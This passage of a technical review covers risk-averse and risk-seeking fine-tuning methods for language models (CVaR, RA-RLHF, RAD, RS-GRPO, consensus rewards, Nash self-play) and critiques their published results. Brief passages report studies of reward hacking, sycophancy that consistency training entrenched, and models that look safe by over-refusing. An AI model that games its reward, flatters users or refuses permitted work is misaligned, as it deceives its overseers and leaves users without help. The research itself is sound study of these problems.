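Every weight r − q is zero or negative, so training lowers the probability of the responses in the tail, and lowers it most for those furthest below q. In ordinary policy gradients, one can subtract any constant from the reward without changing the average gradient, but here the constant has to be q. Tamar and colleagues show that applying the ordinary gradient to the worst samples gives the wrong gradient, however many samples are used. For example, without subtracting q, a tail response with reward 7 would get a weight of +7, and training would make it more likely. Subtracting q = 8 gives it a weight of −1, so training makes it less likely.

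CVaR also has a form with an adjustable threshold η, which Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000:

CVaR_a(r) = max over η of { η − (1/a) E[(η − r)₊] }

The subscript + means that negative values count as 0. For four equally likely rewards of 9, 8, 8 and 7, the CVaR at level 0.25 is 7. Setting η = 8 gives an average shortfall of 0.25 and a value of 8 − 0.25/0.25 = 7. Setting η = 9 gives 5, and η = 6 gives 6. The best η is a quantile at level a, so a program can learn it together with the policy by raising η when less than a fraction a of the rewards fall below it and lowering η when more do.

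### RA-RLHF: the worst episodes in a batch

*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha et al., 2025; presented at NeurIPS 2024) brought CVaR into RLHF with a method called RA-RLHF. At each step, the method samples a batch of prompts, generates a completion for each, and updates the model only on the completions with the lowest returns.

Training on bad completions from the start could leave the model with few successful examples to learn from. RA-RLHF therefore starts from a model fine-tuned on positive text and introduces risk aversion gradually. In one setting, it trained on the whole batch for the first 30 iterations, then discarded a steadily growing share of the best completions until only the worst 20% remained, 95% of the way through training.

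RA-RLHF's update differs from the exact CVaR gradient because it uses PPO, which compares each return with a learned prediction instead of the quantile. This makes no difference on average for a prompt whose completions all fall in the tail, but it can matter when only some of them do.

The models were GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and GPT-J, with 6 billion. In one task they completed film reviews, with a reward for positive sentiment. In two others they completed text from collections of toxic and non-toxic writing, with a reward for low toxicity. Chaudhary and colleagues then looked at the hardest prompts, ranked by the sentiment or toxicity of the prompt itself. These prompts are close to a prompt-level tail, but their ranking doesn't depend on how well the model did.

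| Model and task | Score on hardest prompts, RLHF | Score on hardest prompts, RA-RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, film reviews | −1.16 | −0.44 |
| GPT-2, Jigsaw comments | 1.69 | 2.06 |
| GPT-2, RealToxicityPrompts | 2.56 | 2.83 |
| GPT-J, film reviews | −1.51 | −1.11 |

Higher is better in every row. The toxicity gains are large compared with the variation between training runs (standard deviations below 0.08). The film-review gain for GPT-2 is less certain, because the standard deviations were 0.37 and 0.51 over three runs. The GPT-J result comes from a single run. RA-RLHF did better than RLHF in every quantile of prompts, ranked by the prompts' own scores, and its advantage was clearest on the most negative prompts.

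Models trained with RA-RLHF predicted ordinary text slightly less well than those trained with RLHF. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a fixed passage, here positive film reviews. It rose from 44.3 under RLHF to 47.4 under RA-RLHF for GPT-2, and from 22.1 to 23.0 for GPT-J. Diversity hardly changed. The share of distinct words in GPT-2's reviews fell from 0.887 to 0.874, while the share of distinct word pairs stayed at 0.966.

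RA-RLHF's advantage on easy prompts is surprising, because a method that ignores the best completions shouldn't achieve a higher mean reward than one that maximises the mean. This could happen if ordinary RLHF hadn't finished training, or if RA-RLHF had drifted further from the reference model. RA-RLHF's higher perplexity fits the second explanation, and so does the fact that it adjusts the drift penalty using only the completions it keeps. Shrinking the final tail from a level of 0.4 to 0.2 also raised both the mean reward on 5,000 test prompts, from 1.57 to 1.76, and perplexity, from 46.3 to 48.6. Some of the improvement may therefore come from stronger optimisation rather than from risk aversion.

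Chaudhary and colleagues did not measure within-prompt variance. Their standard deviations describe differences between training runs, not between repeated responses to a prompt.

### The worst of the batch and the worst for each prompt

Because RA-RLHF ranks completions to different prompts against each other, it trains on the pooled tail. Suppose a model gives four responses to each of two prompts, with rewards of 9, 8, 8 and 7 on an easy prompt and 3, 3, 2 and 2 on a hard one. At level 0.25, the pooled tail is the worst two of the eight responses, which are the two 2s from the hard prompt. Taking the worst quarter of each prompt's responses separately would instead select the 7 from the easy prompt and one of the 2s from the hard prompt.

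Different changes to the rewards improve different tails. The next table makes one change to the example at a time. Evening out the easy prompt sets all four of its rewards to 8, and lifting the hard prompt adds 1 to each of its rewards.

| | Within-prompt variance | Response-level CVaR, averaged | Pooled CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.375 | 4.5 | 2 |
| Easy prompt evened out | 0.125 | 5 | 2 |
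| Hard prompt lifted | 0.375 | 5 | 3 |

Making response quality more even on the easy prompt makes the model more consistent, but training on the pooled tail doesn't reward this change. Raising response quality on the hard prompt improves both the pooled tail and the per-prompt tail without changing consistency. Training on each prompt's own tail rewards the two changes equally, so it encourages lower within-prompt variance on every prompt, including easy ones.

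Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) train on the response-level tail in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*. They describe RA-RLHF as having the same objective, but RA-RLHF's algorithm ranks a mixed batch. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) also defines CVaR over a policy's responses. This is one of several objectives that the paper's variant of GRPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm, could optimise.

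### One model for many risk levels

The main aim of Liu and colleagues is to let users choose the risk level a after training. Their policy π(y | x, a) takes the level as an extra input, and training maximises the response-level CVaR of the regularised reward G, averaged over prompts and levels:

E over a and x of CVaR_a(G(x, Y; a))

A small network converts the chosen level into weights for five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers. This increased the smallest model's parameter count by about 1%. Describing the level in the prompt instead worked less well.

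A second small network predicts the threshold η from the prompt and the level. Without it, η would have to be estimated from a handful of responses. In the two-prompt example, the tail on the easy prompt contains only the lowest of the four rewards, 7, which would also be the threshold. That response's weight in the CVaR gradient would be 7 − 7 = 0, so it would contribute nothing to training. A learned threshold of 7.5 would give it a negative weight.

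The policy gradient in this form is

E[(u − (λ/a) 1{G ≤ η}) ∇log π(y | x, a)], with u = η − (1/a)(η − G)₊

The indicator 1{G ≤ η} equals 1 for responses in the tail and 0 otherwise. Subtracting η from u leaves the average gradient unchanged. The difference u − η is 0 above the threshold and (G − η)/a below it, which matches the gradient of Tamar and colleagues. The λ/a term appears because the drift penalty inside G depends on the policy. In ordinary RLHF, the corresponding term averages to zero over all responses, but it doesn't average to zero over the tail alone.

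Liu and colleagues trained with 32 responses per prompt at levels of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. They tested at levels in between, using 64 responses per prompt. One of the three tasks was to avoid harmful answers, and a model trained to judge harm scored the responses. The following scores are averages over the worst fifth of responses to each prompt on that task.

| | Pythia-70M | Pythia-2.8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
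|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.78 | −2.70 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 5.62 | 5.68 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 8.53 | 8.59 |
| RA-RLHF trained at 0.2 | 8.58 | 8.57 | 8.63 |
| Risk-conditioned, set to 0.2 | 8.54 | 8.61 | 8.68 |

On these numbers, a single adjustable model does about as well as a separate model trained for a given level. The setting also clearly affects the score. On the worst fifth of responses, Pythia-70M scored 8.55 with the setting at 0.16 and 6.12 with it at 0.46.

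However, some of the published numbers can't be right as described. On film reviews, the score is a probability, so it can't exceed 1. The RA-RLHF version of Pythia-70M trained at 0.9 reportedly averages 0.29 over the worst fifth of responses and 0.89 over the worst four-fifths. But the worst four-fifths include the worst fifth, so their average would be only 0.82 even if all the other responses scored 1.

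The results for larger models follow a pattern that separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce. For the five RA-RLHF models trained at fixed levels, each Pythia-2.8B score on the harm task is exactly 0.05 higher than the Pythia-70M score. The difference is exactly 0.01 on every film-review score and 0.005 on every toxicity score, for 60 matching differences in all. The Llama scores on the harm task are almost all 0.11 above those of Pythia-70M. Until someone explains these patterns, the tables are weak evidence for the size of the gains and for whether they carry over to larger models, though the method's derivation doesn't depend on the tables.

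Liu and colleagues also report that their training method did better than RA-RLHF at most levels when each method produced a separate model per level. They attribute this to the gradient-based optimization. But the two methods differ in the tail they target as well as in their algorithm, and the comparison measures results on the response-level tail, which only Liu and colleagues' method targets directly.

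They reported standard deviations across five random seeds but not within-prompt variance, although 64 responses per prompt would have been plenty to estimate it.

### Improving the whole distribution of costs

Other methods still maximise mean reward but add a limit on harm. Safe RLHF (2023) trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score harmfulness, then maximises the mean helpfulness score while keeping the mean harmfulness score below a threshold.

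Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, tighten that limit in a method called HC-RLHF:

mean cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ threshold

The extra term in HC-RLHF, K times the standard deviation of the cost, allows for uncertainty about the mean rather than penalizing inconsistency. K shrinks as the sample grows, and in the simplest version it is about 0.05 for 1,000 samples at 95% confidence. The standard deviation is pooled over prompts and responses, so it doesn't separate within-prompt from between-prompt variance. A final test on held-out prompts also checks only the mean, and if the model fails, HC-RLHF returns no model. A model with rare but very harmful responses can pass as long as its mean cost is low enough.

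Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, set a more demanding goal with their method, RAD. They want the trained model's costs to be lower than those of a reference model at every quantile:

Q_new(u) ≤ Q_ref(u) for every u between 0 and 1

This relation is called first-order stochastic dominance. If it holds, the mean cost and the average cost of the worst fraction of responses can't be higher than the reference model's, whatever the fraction.

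RAD pools costs over prompts and responses, so even a model that fully dominates the reference can have higher costs on individual prompts. Suppose the reference model always has cost 0 on one prompt and 10 on another, and a new model always has cost 9 on the first and 0 on the second. Sorted from low to high, the reference model's costs are 0 and 10 and the new model's are 0 and 9, so the new model dominates. But for someone who uses only the first prompt, the cost rises from 0 to 9.

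Exact dominance is also hard to train for. RAD instead requires the total improvement over quantiles to reach a chosen amount κ:

∫ (Q_ref(u) − Q_new(u))₊ du ≥ κ

The integral leaves out quantiles where the new model is worse. If every response from the reference model has a cost of 20, a new model could have a cost of 5 on 90% of responses and 100 on the other 10%. Its total improvement would be 0.9 × 15 = 13.5, enough to satisfy the experiments' κ of 10, but its worst tenth would have five times the reference model's cost. The constraint therefore encourages dominance but doesn't ensure it. The paper's guarantee applies only if no quantile gets worse, which the researchers say is typically close to true by the end of training.

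Giving the quantiles different weights partly addresses this. If only the worst tenth of costs has any weight, the new model's lower costs on ordinary responses in this example don't count toward the constraint. To make the constraint trainable, RAD estimates the quantiles from samples. It computes how the constraint changes with each quantile using a smoothed version of optimal transport, a way of matching two distributions.

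The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B with two responses per prompt. They compared RAD with Safe RLHF under a similarly strict limit on mean cost, using both the cost model from training and GPT-4o-mini as an independent judge. GPT-4o-mini compared answers to HarmBench, a set of adversarial harmful requests not used in training.

| | Responses judged safe by the cost model | HarmBench: less harmful / tie / more harmful than Safe RLHF |
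|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 93% | – |
| RAD, equal weights | 92% | 38% / 22% / 40% |
| RAD, weight on the worst tenth | 97% | 29% / 47% / 25% |
| RAD, exponential weights | 96% | 28% / 52% / 20% |

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth gave that tail a lower cost than Safe RLHF's but raised the average cost, as one would expect from risk-averse training. This version's lead on HarmBench is small compared with standard deviations of 7 to 8 percentage points between training runs. The exponential version's lead is somewhat clearer. RAD's developers did not measure within-prompt variance, and two responses per prompt would give only a rough estimate of it for any single prompt.

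### Too few bad responses

A CVaR gradient, like a CVaR estimate, relies on the few samples in the tail. Liu and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt, so about three fall in the tail at level 0.1. Tamar and colleagues noted in their original paper that the gradient becomes very noisy at low levels, and suggested importance sampling to produce more bad outcomes.

The method has other problems besides noise. Luo and Delage (2026) note in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* that it discards its successes, so it can't learn from them, and that the gradient can vanish if all the rewards in the tail are equal. Pass-or-fail rewards make this likely. If a model passes a prompt with probability p, its response-level CVaR at level 0.25 is 0 for every p up to 0.75. Raising the pass rate from 10% to 70% therefore leaves CVaR unchanged, while each percentage point above 75%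 raises it by four points. Like pass^k, this objective favors prompts that the model has nearly mastered over those that it usually fails.

RA-RLHF's gradual schedule addresses this problem by letting the model learn from all its completions early in training. Return capping instead lowers every reward above the tail's edge to that edge, then maximises the mean. With a cap of 8, rewards of 9, 8, 8 and 7 become 8, 8, 8 and 7, so good responses still contribute to training, but improving them beyond 8 has no benefit. A third approach mixes in a policy trained on the mean, but this works mainly when the risk-neutral and risk-averse choices usually agree.

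Luo and Delage add a term that learns the tail's quantiles from all the data. In their tests, this method needed far fewer samples than the plain CVaR gradient, but the tests covered general reinforcement learning, where rewards can arrive at each step. A reward model usually scores only complete responses, so the benefit for language models might be smaller.

### Errors in the reward model

Training on the lowest-scoring responses also concentrates the reward model's mistakes. Suppose 1% of responses are good but get very low scores. They would make up 1% of the data in ordinary RLHF but a fifth of the data when training on the worst 5%, where the language model would learn to avoid them.

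The opposite mistake is giving bad responses high scores. In one of Chaudhary and colleagues' examples, the prompt was a review that called a film awful and its plot stupid, and stopped after the words "The acting". The RA-RLHF model continued "was fantastic and I loved." The sentiment score was 0.69, compared with −1.50 for the ordinary RLHF completion. The reward model measured sentiment, so it didn't penalise the contradiction.

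An independent judge can catch some of these errors. Liu and colleagues had Gemma 4 31B score the safety of responses from Pythia-70M, and the risk-conditioned model beat the untrained one on nearly every harm prompt. The risk-conditioned model did slightly worse than RA-RLHF models trained for the same risk level, which won 52% to 56% of the comparisons. The wins over the untrained model support the claim that the training reduced harm, but a win rate doesn't measure how bad the worst responses are. Liu and colleagues suggest a better test, in which people score several responses to each prompt and the evaluator averages the lowest scores.

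### Safe answers that help nobody

A model can also improve its worst harm scores by refusing too much. If it refused every request, its harm score would not vary within a prompt and would look excellent in all three tails, but the model would be useless. Methods that score helpfulness and harm separately can at least detect this. In the RAD experiments, putting all the weight on the worst tenth of costs made responses less helpful than Safe RLHF's, as measured by the reward model, while equal and exponential weights kept helpfulness about the same.

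An adjustable risk level helps somewhat, because a medical service could choose a lower level than a creative-writing tool. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no generally accepted way to choose the level, and they warn that users could deliberately pick a less cautious one.

*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) studies the same conflict in reinforcement learning outside language models. It examines when training can control the worst costs without reducing task success, and measures CVaR on complete episodes after training. It also notes that one earlier method trained on tail costs but reported only mean costs in its main safety benchmark. A fair test of a language model would report both the harm from its worst responses and the mean helpfulness of all responses in the same sample, so that the model couldn't look safer just by refusing more.

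## Training that changes variance without targeting bad outcomes

Training can change how consistent a model is even when its objective doesn't target bad outcomes. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a standard method for training models on mathematics and code, a model learns only from prompts on which its responses differ in quality. One variant of GRPO favors the best responses and probably makes models less consistent, while others reward agreement directly. The original results for the three variants described below don't include any measure of the lower tail.

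### Learning from disagreement

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of G responses and computes each one's advantage by comparing its reward with the rest of the group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Training then makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out the size of this update for pass-or-fail rewards. If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is

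σ = √(k(G − k)) / G

Each correct response has an advantage of (1 − k/G)/σ, and each incorrect one has −(k/G)/σ. Let s₊ and s₋ be the averages of ∇log π(y | x) over the correct and incorrect responses. Averaging over the group gives

update = (k/G)(1 − k/G)/σ × (s₊ − s₋) = σ (s₊ − s₋)

because (k/G)(1 − k/G) equals σ². With eight responses, σ is 0.5 when four are correct, 0.33 when one or seven are, and 0 when all eight get the same result. The formula leaves out GRPO's limit on large updates and its penalty for drifting from a reference model.

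A model therefore learns nothing from a prompt it always fails. If its success rate on a prompt is p, all G responses get the same result with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. For model A, which passes every prompt with probability 0.9, this would happen in 43% of groups of eight, and the rest would still help it improve. For model B, which always passes 90 prompts and always fails ten, it would happen in every group. Without a drift penalty, GRPO would leave B unchanged, including its bad prompt-level tail.

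Real models are less extreme, but unanimous groups are common. Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems that Llama 3.1 8B had attempted 64 times each. They calculated that 44% of groups of eight responses would be unanimous, as would 17% of groups of 64. The model never solved 4.0% of the problems. In five actual GRPO runs, *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) found no variation in 68% of the groups for prompts labeled unlearnable, so about a third of those groups still provided some signal. The share without variation was 53% for learnable prompts and 21% for easy ones.

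A model may still improve on a prompt it always fails by learning from other prompts. But that prompt can hinder learning if training includes a drift penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained a small Qwen model only on problems where all 512 responses had passed or all had failed. The advantages vanished, and the drift penalty dominated the update.

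DAPO, a common variant of GRPO, discards unanimous groups and samples others in their place, which avoids wasted updates but doesn't help with the discarded prompts. Dr. GRPO, another common variant, doesn't divide by the standard deviation σ, so its update is proportional to σ² and shrinks faster than GRPO's as a group nears agreement. In a simulation by Bay and Yearick, the hardest quarter of prompts reached a success rate of 0.99 under GRPO and 0.88 under Dr. GRPO after the same number of steps. However, each simulated prompt had its own parameter, so improving on one couldn't affect another.

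### Rewarding the best responses

Ordinary GRPO often raises pass@1 while lowering pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, because the model settles on a few kinds of solution. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, try to prevent this with a risk-seeking version, RS-GRPO. For each prompt, it maximises

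J_γ = (1/γ) log E[exp(γ r)]

This is entropic risk with β = −γ, so a larger γ gives more weight to the best responses. The advantage becomes

Aᵢ = (1/γ) (exp(γ rᵢ) / (mean of exp(γ rⱼ) over the group) − 1)

Suppose three responses have rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1. Subtracting the mean gives ordinary advantages of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. At γ = 4, the risk-seeking advantages are about −0.24, −0.16 and 0.40, so training discourages the middle response too. This can help a model leave a good solution for a better one. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, Jiang and colleagues started training near an action with a reward of 0.6. Ordinary training stayed near that action, while training with γ of at least 4 found the best action, which had a reward of 1.

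With pass-or-fail rewards there are no middling responses, and the effect is different. The formula for the advantage then reduces to the ordinary update without division by σ, multiplied by a weight that is larger for harder prompts:

(e^γ − 1) / (γ (1 + (k/G)(e^γ − 1)))

The table gives the resulting update size for groups of eight. Only comparisons within a column are meaningful, because the learning rate can rescale a whole column.

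| Correct responses | GRPO | Without dividing by σ | RS-GRPO, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 6 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 7 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A prompt with one success in eight now has almost four times the influence of a prompt with seven. But a prompt with no successes still has no influence, and Jiang and colleagues removed unanimous groups from training anyway.

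They trained five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on MATH500 and five smaller sets of problems from recent mathematics competitions. The following table gives average pass@1 and pass@32 for three of the models.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | RS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 6.7% / 30.5% | 21.4% / 37.5% | 21.3% / 42.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 4.9% / 28.7% | 26.6% / 45.3% | 28.6% / 48.3% |
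| Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.8% / 38.4% | 27.7% / 48.1% | 30.3% / 53.1% |

RS-GRPO scored 3 to 5 points higher than GRPO on pass@32 in these runs and lost almost nothing on pass@1. With more than 256 attempts per problem, ordinary GRPO did worse than the untrained model in all three cases, while RS-GRPO did better. But even RS-GRPO fell behind the untrained model at large k for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Raising γ to 4 or 8 increased the share of training problems solved at least once but made the average reward grow more slowly. Jiang and colleagues recommend γ = 2.

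### What risk-seeking training should do to variance

For small γ, J_γ is close to the mean reward plus γ/2 times the reward variance. With graded rewards, RS-GRPO therefore directly rewards inconsistency among responses to the same prompt. Training can still produce a consistent model, because J_γ is highest when every response gets the best possible reward. In the toy problem, the trained policy almost always chose the best action.

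With pass-or-fail rewards, a higher success rate on a prompt always raises J_γ, so any pressure towards inconsistency must come from trade-offs between prompts. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about training on pass@k. On any single prompt, the same change to the model raises both pass@k and pass@1, but the two objectives weight prompts differently, so they can conflict when prompts share parameters.

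For a prompt with success rate p, the risk-seeking objective is

J_γ = (1/γ) log(1 + p(e^γ − 1))

This curve flattens as p rises, so a gain on a hard prompt counts for more than an equal gain on an easy one. RS-GRPO is therefore risk-seeking over responses but risk-averse over prompts. At a given overall accuracy, it favors more even success rates across prompts, which lowers between-prompt variance and raises within-prompt variance by the same amount.

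*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) analyzes a simple model in which a policy chooses among fixed solution strategies with the same probabilities on every prompt. If each strategy has some prompts on which only it works, any change to these probabilities that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on at least one prompt, because using one strategy more means using another less.

Suppose one strategy solves 80 of 100 prompts, another solves the remaining 20, and the starting policy uses each strategy half the time. The table shows where each kind of training would end if it fully maximised its objective.

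| | Start | Risk-neutral | Risk-seeking, γ = 2 | Risk-seeking, γ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the first strategy | 50% | 100% | 89% | 80% |
| Mean score (pass@1) | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| pass@32 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Within-prompt variance | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Prompt-level CVaR, 20% | 0.50 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Response-level CVaR, 20%, averaged over prompts | 0 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

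Risk-neutral training makes the model perfectly consistent but severely worsens its prompt-level tail performance. Risk-seeking training preserves some of that performance but reduces consistency and worsens the response-level tail. Training that maximised the risk-averse entropic objective over responses would have the same result as risk-neutral training, because that objective gives more weight to gains on easy prompts.

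Liu's assumption is strong, because a real language model can choose a strategy after reading the prompt and can learn new ones. Liu also proves that if each prompt had its own policy, idealized training would never lower any success rate. The example predicts a lower pass@1 for RS-GRPO than for GRPO, but in real models RS-GRPO mostly matched or improved on GRPO's pass@1. Escaping solutions that were good but not the best may have mattered more in those models than competition between prompts.

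Jiang and colleagues compared GRPO and RS-GRPO versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B problem by problem, using 1,024 responses per problem, but did not measure within-prompt variance or any lower tail. Under RS-GRPO, 8% of problems moved from a success rate of 0 to one of up to 0.4, and 3% moved the other way. Another 3% dropped from a perfect score to between 0.6 and 1, while 1% did the opposite. On net, problems moved from zero variance to some variance at both ends, as expected. The evidence is thin because the five competition sets contain fewer than 200 problems in total, so each percentage point is only one or two problems. RS-GRPO also produced more distinct final answers, but that alone doesn't show that score variance rose.

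### Rewarding agreement between translations

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text Generation*, push in the opposite direction. Their method, C-GRPO, needs no correct answers. It rewards a response for resembling the others sampled for the same prompt:

r(yᵢ) = (1/G) Σⱼ u(yᵢ, yⱼ)

Here u is BLEURT, a learned measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. A model that gave the same response every time would earn nearly the maximum reward, whether or not the response was good. C-GRPO therefore depends on the original model's typical responses being better than its unusual ones.

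This assumption seems to hold well enough for translation from English. Ichihara and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with 32 responses per prompt and no drift penalty. They scored single translations into Japanese, Chinese and German with COMET, a different measure that also uses a human reference translation. The average score rose from 0.616 to 0.719. Training with random rewards reached only 0.638, so most of the gain came from rewarding agreement. Sampling 32 translations from the original model and picking the one most similar to the others gave 0.711.

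The researchers sampled several Japanese translations of each of 32 English sentences from Llama at successive stages of training and scored them against a reference translation. Mean quality rose, while the variance in quality across repeated translations fell, mostly between steps 1,000 and 4,000 of about 8,200. This is more informative than showing only that the translations became more alike, because the scores also measure how good they were. Variance fell less in a similar test on news summaries.

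A higher mean and a lower within-prompt variance raise the lower bound on response-level CVaR, so the worst responses to each prompt probably improved at moderate CVaR levels. But Ichihara and colleagues reported neither the worst translations of each sentence nor the worst sentences. In one of their examples, the trained model translated "3 minutes to go..." as if something would take three minutes to finish. C-GRPO rewards a misreading like this if every sample contains it.

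### Agreeing on the wrong answer

Mathematics problems have short final answers, so a simpler agreement reward can give 1 to responses with the most common answer in the group and 0 to all others. If a model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives one particular wrong answer the other 60%, this reward pushes it towards always being wrong. The within-prompt variance of its true score would then fall from 0.24 to 0, and its success rate would fall from 40% to 0%.

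*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that long training on rewards derived from a model's own outputs can lead it to exploit the reward and can make its performance collapse. *From the Inside Out* (2026) reports a milder case, in which Qwen2.5-7B was trained on a set of competition problems. The share of responses giving the majority answer rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with true ones, but accuracy did not improve accordingly.

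Majority votes can still be a useful training signal. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) compared the updates from majority-vote and true rewards in five models and found that the two pointed in almost the same direction. Many of the votes were wrong, but their errors pushed the model in unrelated directions on different prompts and mostly canceled out in a large batch. This helps explain why average accuracy can rise, but it is weaker evidence of improvement on individual prompts where the majority is wrong. Training on true rewards also still led to higher majority-vote accuracy on new problems than training on majority votes did.

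### Agreement across wordings

A model can also be consistent across different wordings of the same question. This is a kind of between-prompt consistency and need not affect how much repeated answers to one wording vary. Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, trained Llama 3.2 1B on pairs of questions about jobs and investments that differed only in the user's stated gender. The reward combined two parts:

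R = a H + b F, with a + b = 1

H is the entropy of the symbols in a response, which Prabhune and colleagues use to measure how much information the response contains. F is higher when the responses to the two versions of a question have similar entropy.

On job questions, average entropy was 4.56 for men and 4.62 for women before training, and 4.56 for both afterwards. On investment questions, the gap shrank from 0.21 to 0.03, but neither gap was statistically significant before training. Of 51 individual questions, three showed a significant difference before training and two did afterwards, which is about what chance alone would produce.

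Entropy is also a poor measure of whether two answers agree. "Take the job, not the loan" and "Take the loan, not the job" contain the same letters, so they have the same entropy despite giving opposite advice. Prabhune and colleagues did not measure whether the advice was correct, how much it varied across repeated samples, or how bad the worst advice was.

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested more directly whether training for agreement makes bad behavior more common. They trained open-weight models to misbehave, then applied seven methods that encourage agreement across samples, wordings or answer formats. Two of the methods reduced reward hacking, meaning exploiting flaws in how a task is graded, in 80% of runs. But every method increased sycophancy more often than it reduced it. Sycophancy, measured here as confirming a user's wrong answer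 to a mathematics problem, fell in only 12% to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani expected stable bad behaviors to grow and fragile ones to shrink. They also prove that choosing the highest-scoring of several responses increases misbehavior if higher-scoring responses are more likely to be bad, and that the increase is larger when there are more responses to choose from. Fragile failures did become less common, but much of the reduction also appeared when they trained models on their own responses without selecting for agreement, so agreement may not have caused it. They measured the average rate of misbehavior over all prompts, which can fall even if a model starts to misbehave every time on a few of them.

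## Risk-sensitive preference games: a study that measured both

Horwitz and colleagues trained language models with and without risk aversion, then measured how much each model's answers to the same prompt varied and how well it did on its worst prompts. They conclude that lower variance alone does not lead to tail robustness. In their results, however, the two properties mostly improved together, and it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from risk aversion.

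### Training a model against its own answers

Ordinary RLHF gives every response a single reward. This works only if preferences form a ranking. If people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of rewards can fit their choices. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives such cycles as the reason some researchers treat preference training as a game instead.

In the game proposed by *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), two policies each answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates P(y ≻ y′), the probability that a person would prefer y to y′. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) writes the first player's payoff as

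E[P(y ≻ y′)] − λ KL(π₁‖π₀) + λ KL(π₂‖π₀)

Here y comes from π₁, y′ comes from π₂, and π₀ is the reference model. Each player is rewarded for winning and penalized for drifting from the reference. The two payoffs add up to 1, so one player's gain is the other's loss.

At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its policy alone. In the cycle of A, B and C, with certain preferences and no drift penalty, the equilibrium is to give each answer a third of the time. Both players face the same problem, so they end up with the same policy, and a developer can train one model against a copy of itself. This is called self-play. The equilibrium policy satisfies

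π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(w(y)/λ)

where w(y) is the average win rate of response y against the policy's own responses. The best policy in ordinary RLHF has the same form, with the reward in place of the win rate. But a win rate changes whenever the model changes, so simple self-play can circle around the equilibrium without reaching it.

One remedy, Nash-MD, trains the model against a mixture of itself and the reference model. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) instead takes a trial step, checks how the model would do against the opponent after that step, and uses the result to take the real step. EGPO provably converges to the equilibrium at an exponential rate, though each update requires two iterations. The proof assumes that every possible response has its own adjustable parameter, which is not true of a real language model.

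### Risk over the opponent's answers

Horwitz and colleagues replace the average win rate with a risk measure. The score w(y) becomes either the entropic risk or the CVaR of P(y ≻ y″) over the opponent's responses y″ to the same prompt. Both give more weight to the responses y″ that y is least likely to beat.

Suppose the opponent gives eight responses. Response X beats each of them with probability 0.6, while response Y beats six with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.2. Y has the higher mean, 0.725 compared with 0.6, so risk-neutral training would favor it. But Y's CVaR at the 25% level is 0.2 and its entropic score at β = 10 is 0.34, while X scores 0.6 on both, so risk-averse training would favor X.

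The risk in training therefore comes from the opponent's responses, whereas the two measures in the tests concern the model's own responses and the prompts:

| Quantity | What varies | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Risk measure in training | The opponent's responses to one prompt | Nothing else; it scores a single response |
| Variance in the tests | The model's own responses to one prompt | Prompts and opponents |
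| CVaR in the tests | Prompts | The model's responses and opponents |

RA-RLHF and similar methods train on the lowest-scoring of the model's own responses. Aversion to opponent risk can instead make training compare each response mainly with the best answers the model can give. This happens when some responses are simply better than others, because every response then does worst against the opponent's best ones.

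In an invented example, a model gives a strong response 25% of the time, a typical one 50% and a weak one 25%. It plays against a copy of itself.

| Response | Wins against strong | Wins against typical | Wins against weak | Mean | CVaR, 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
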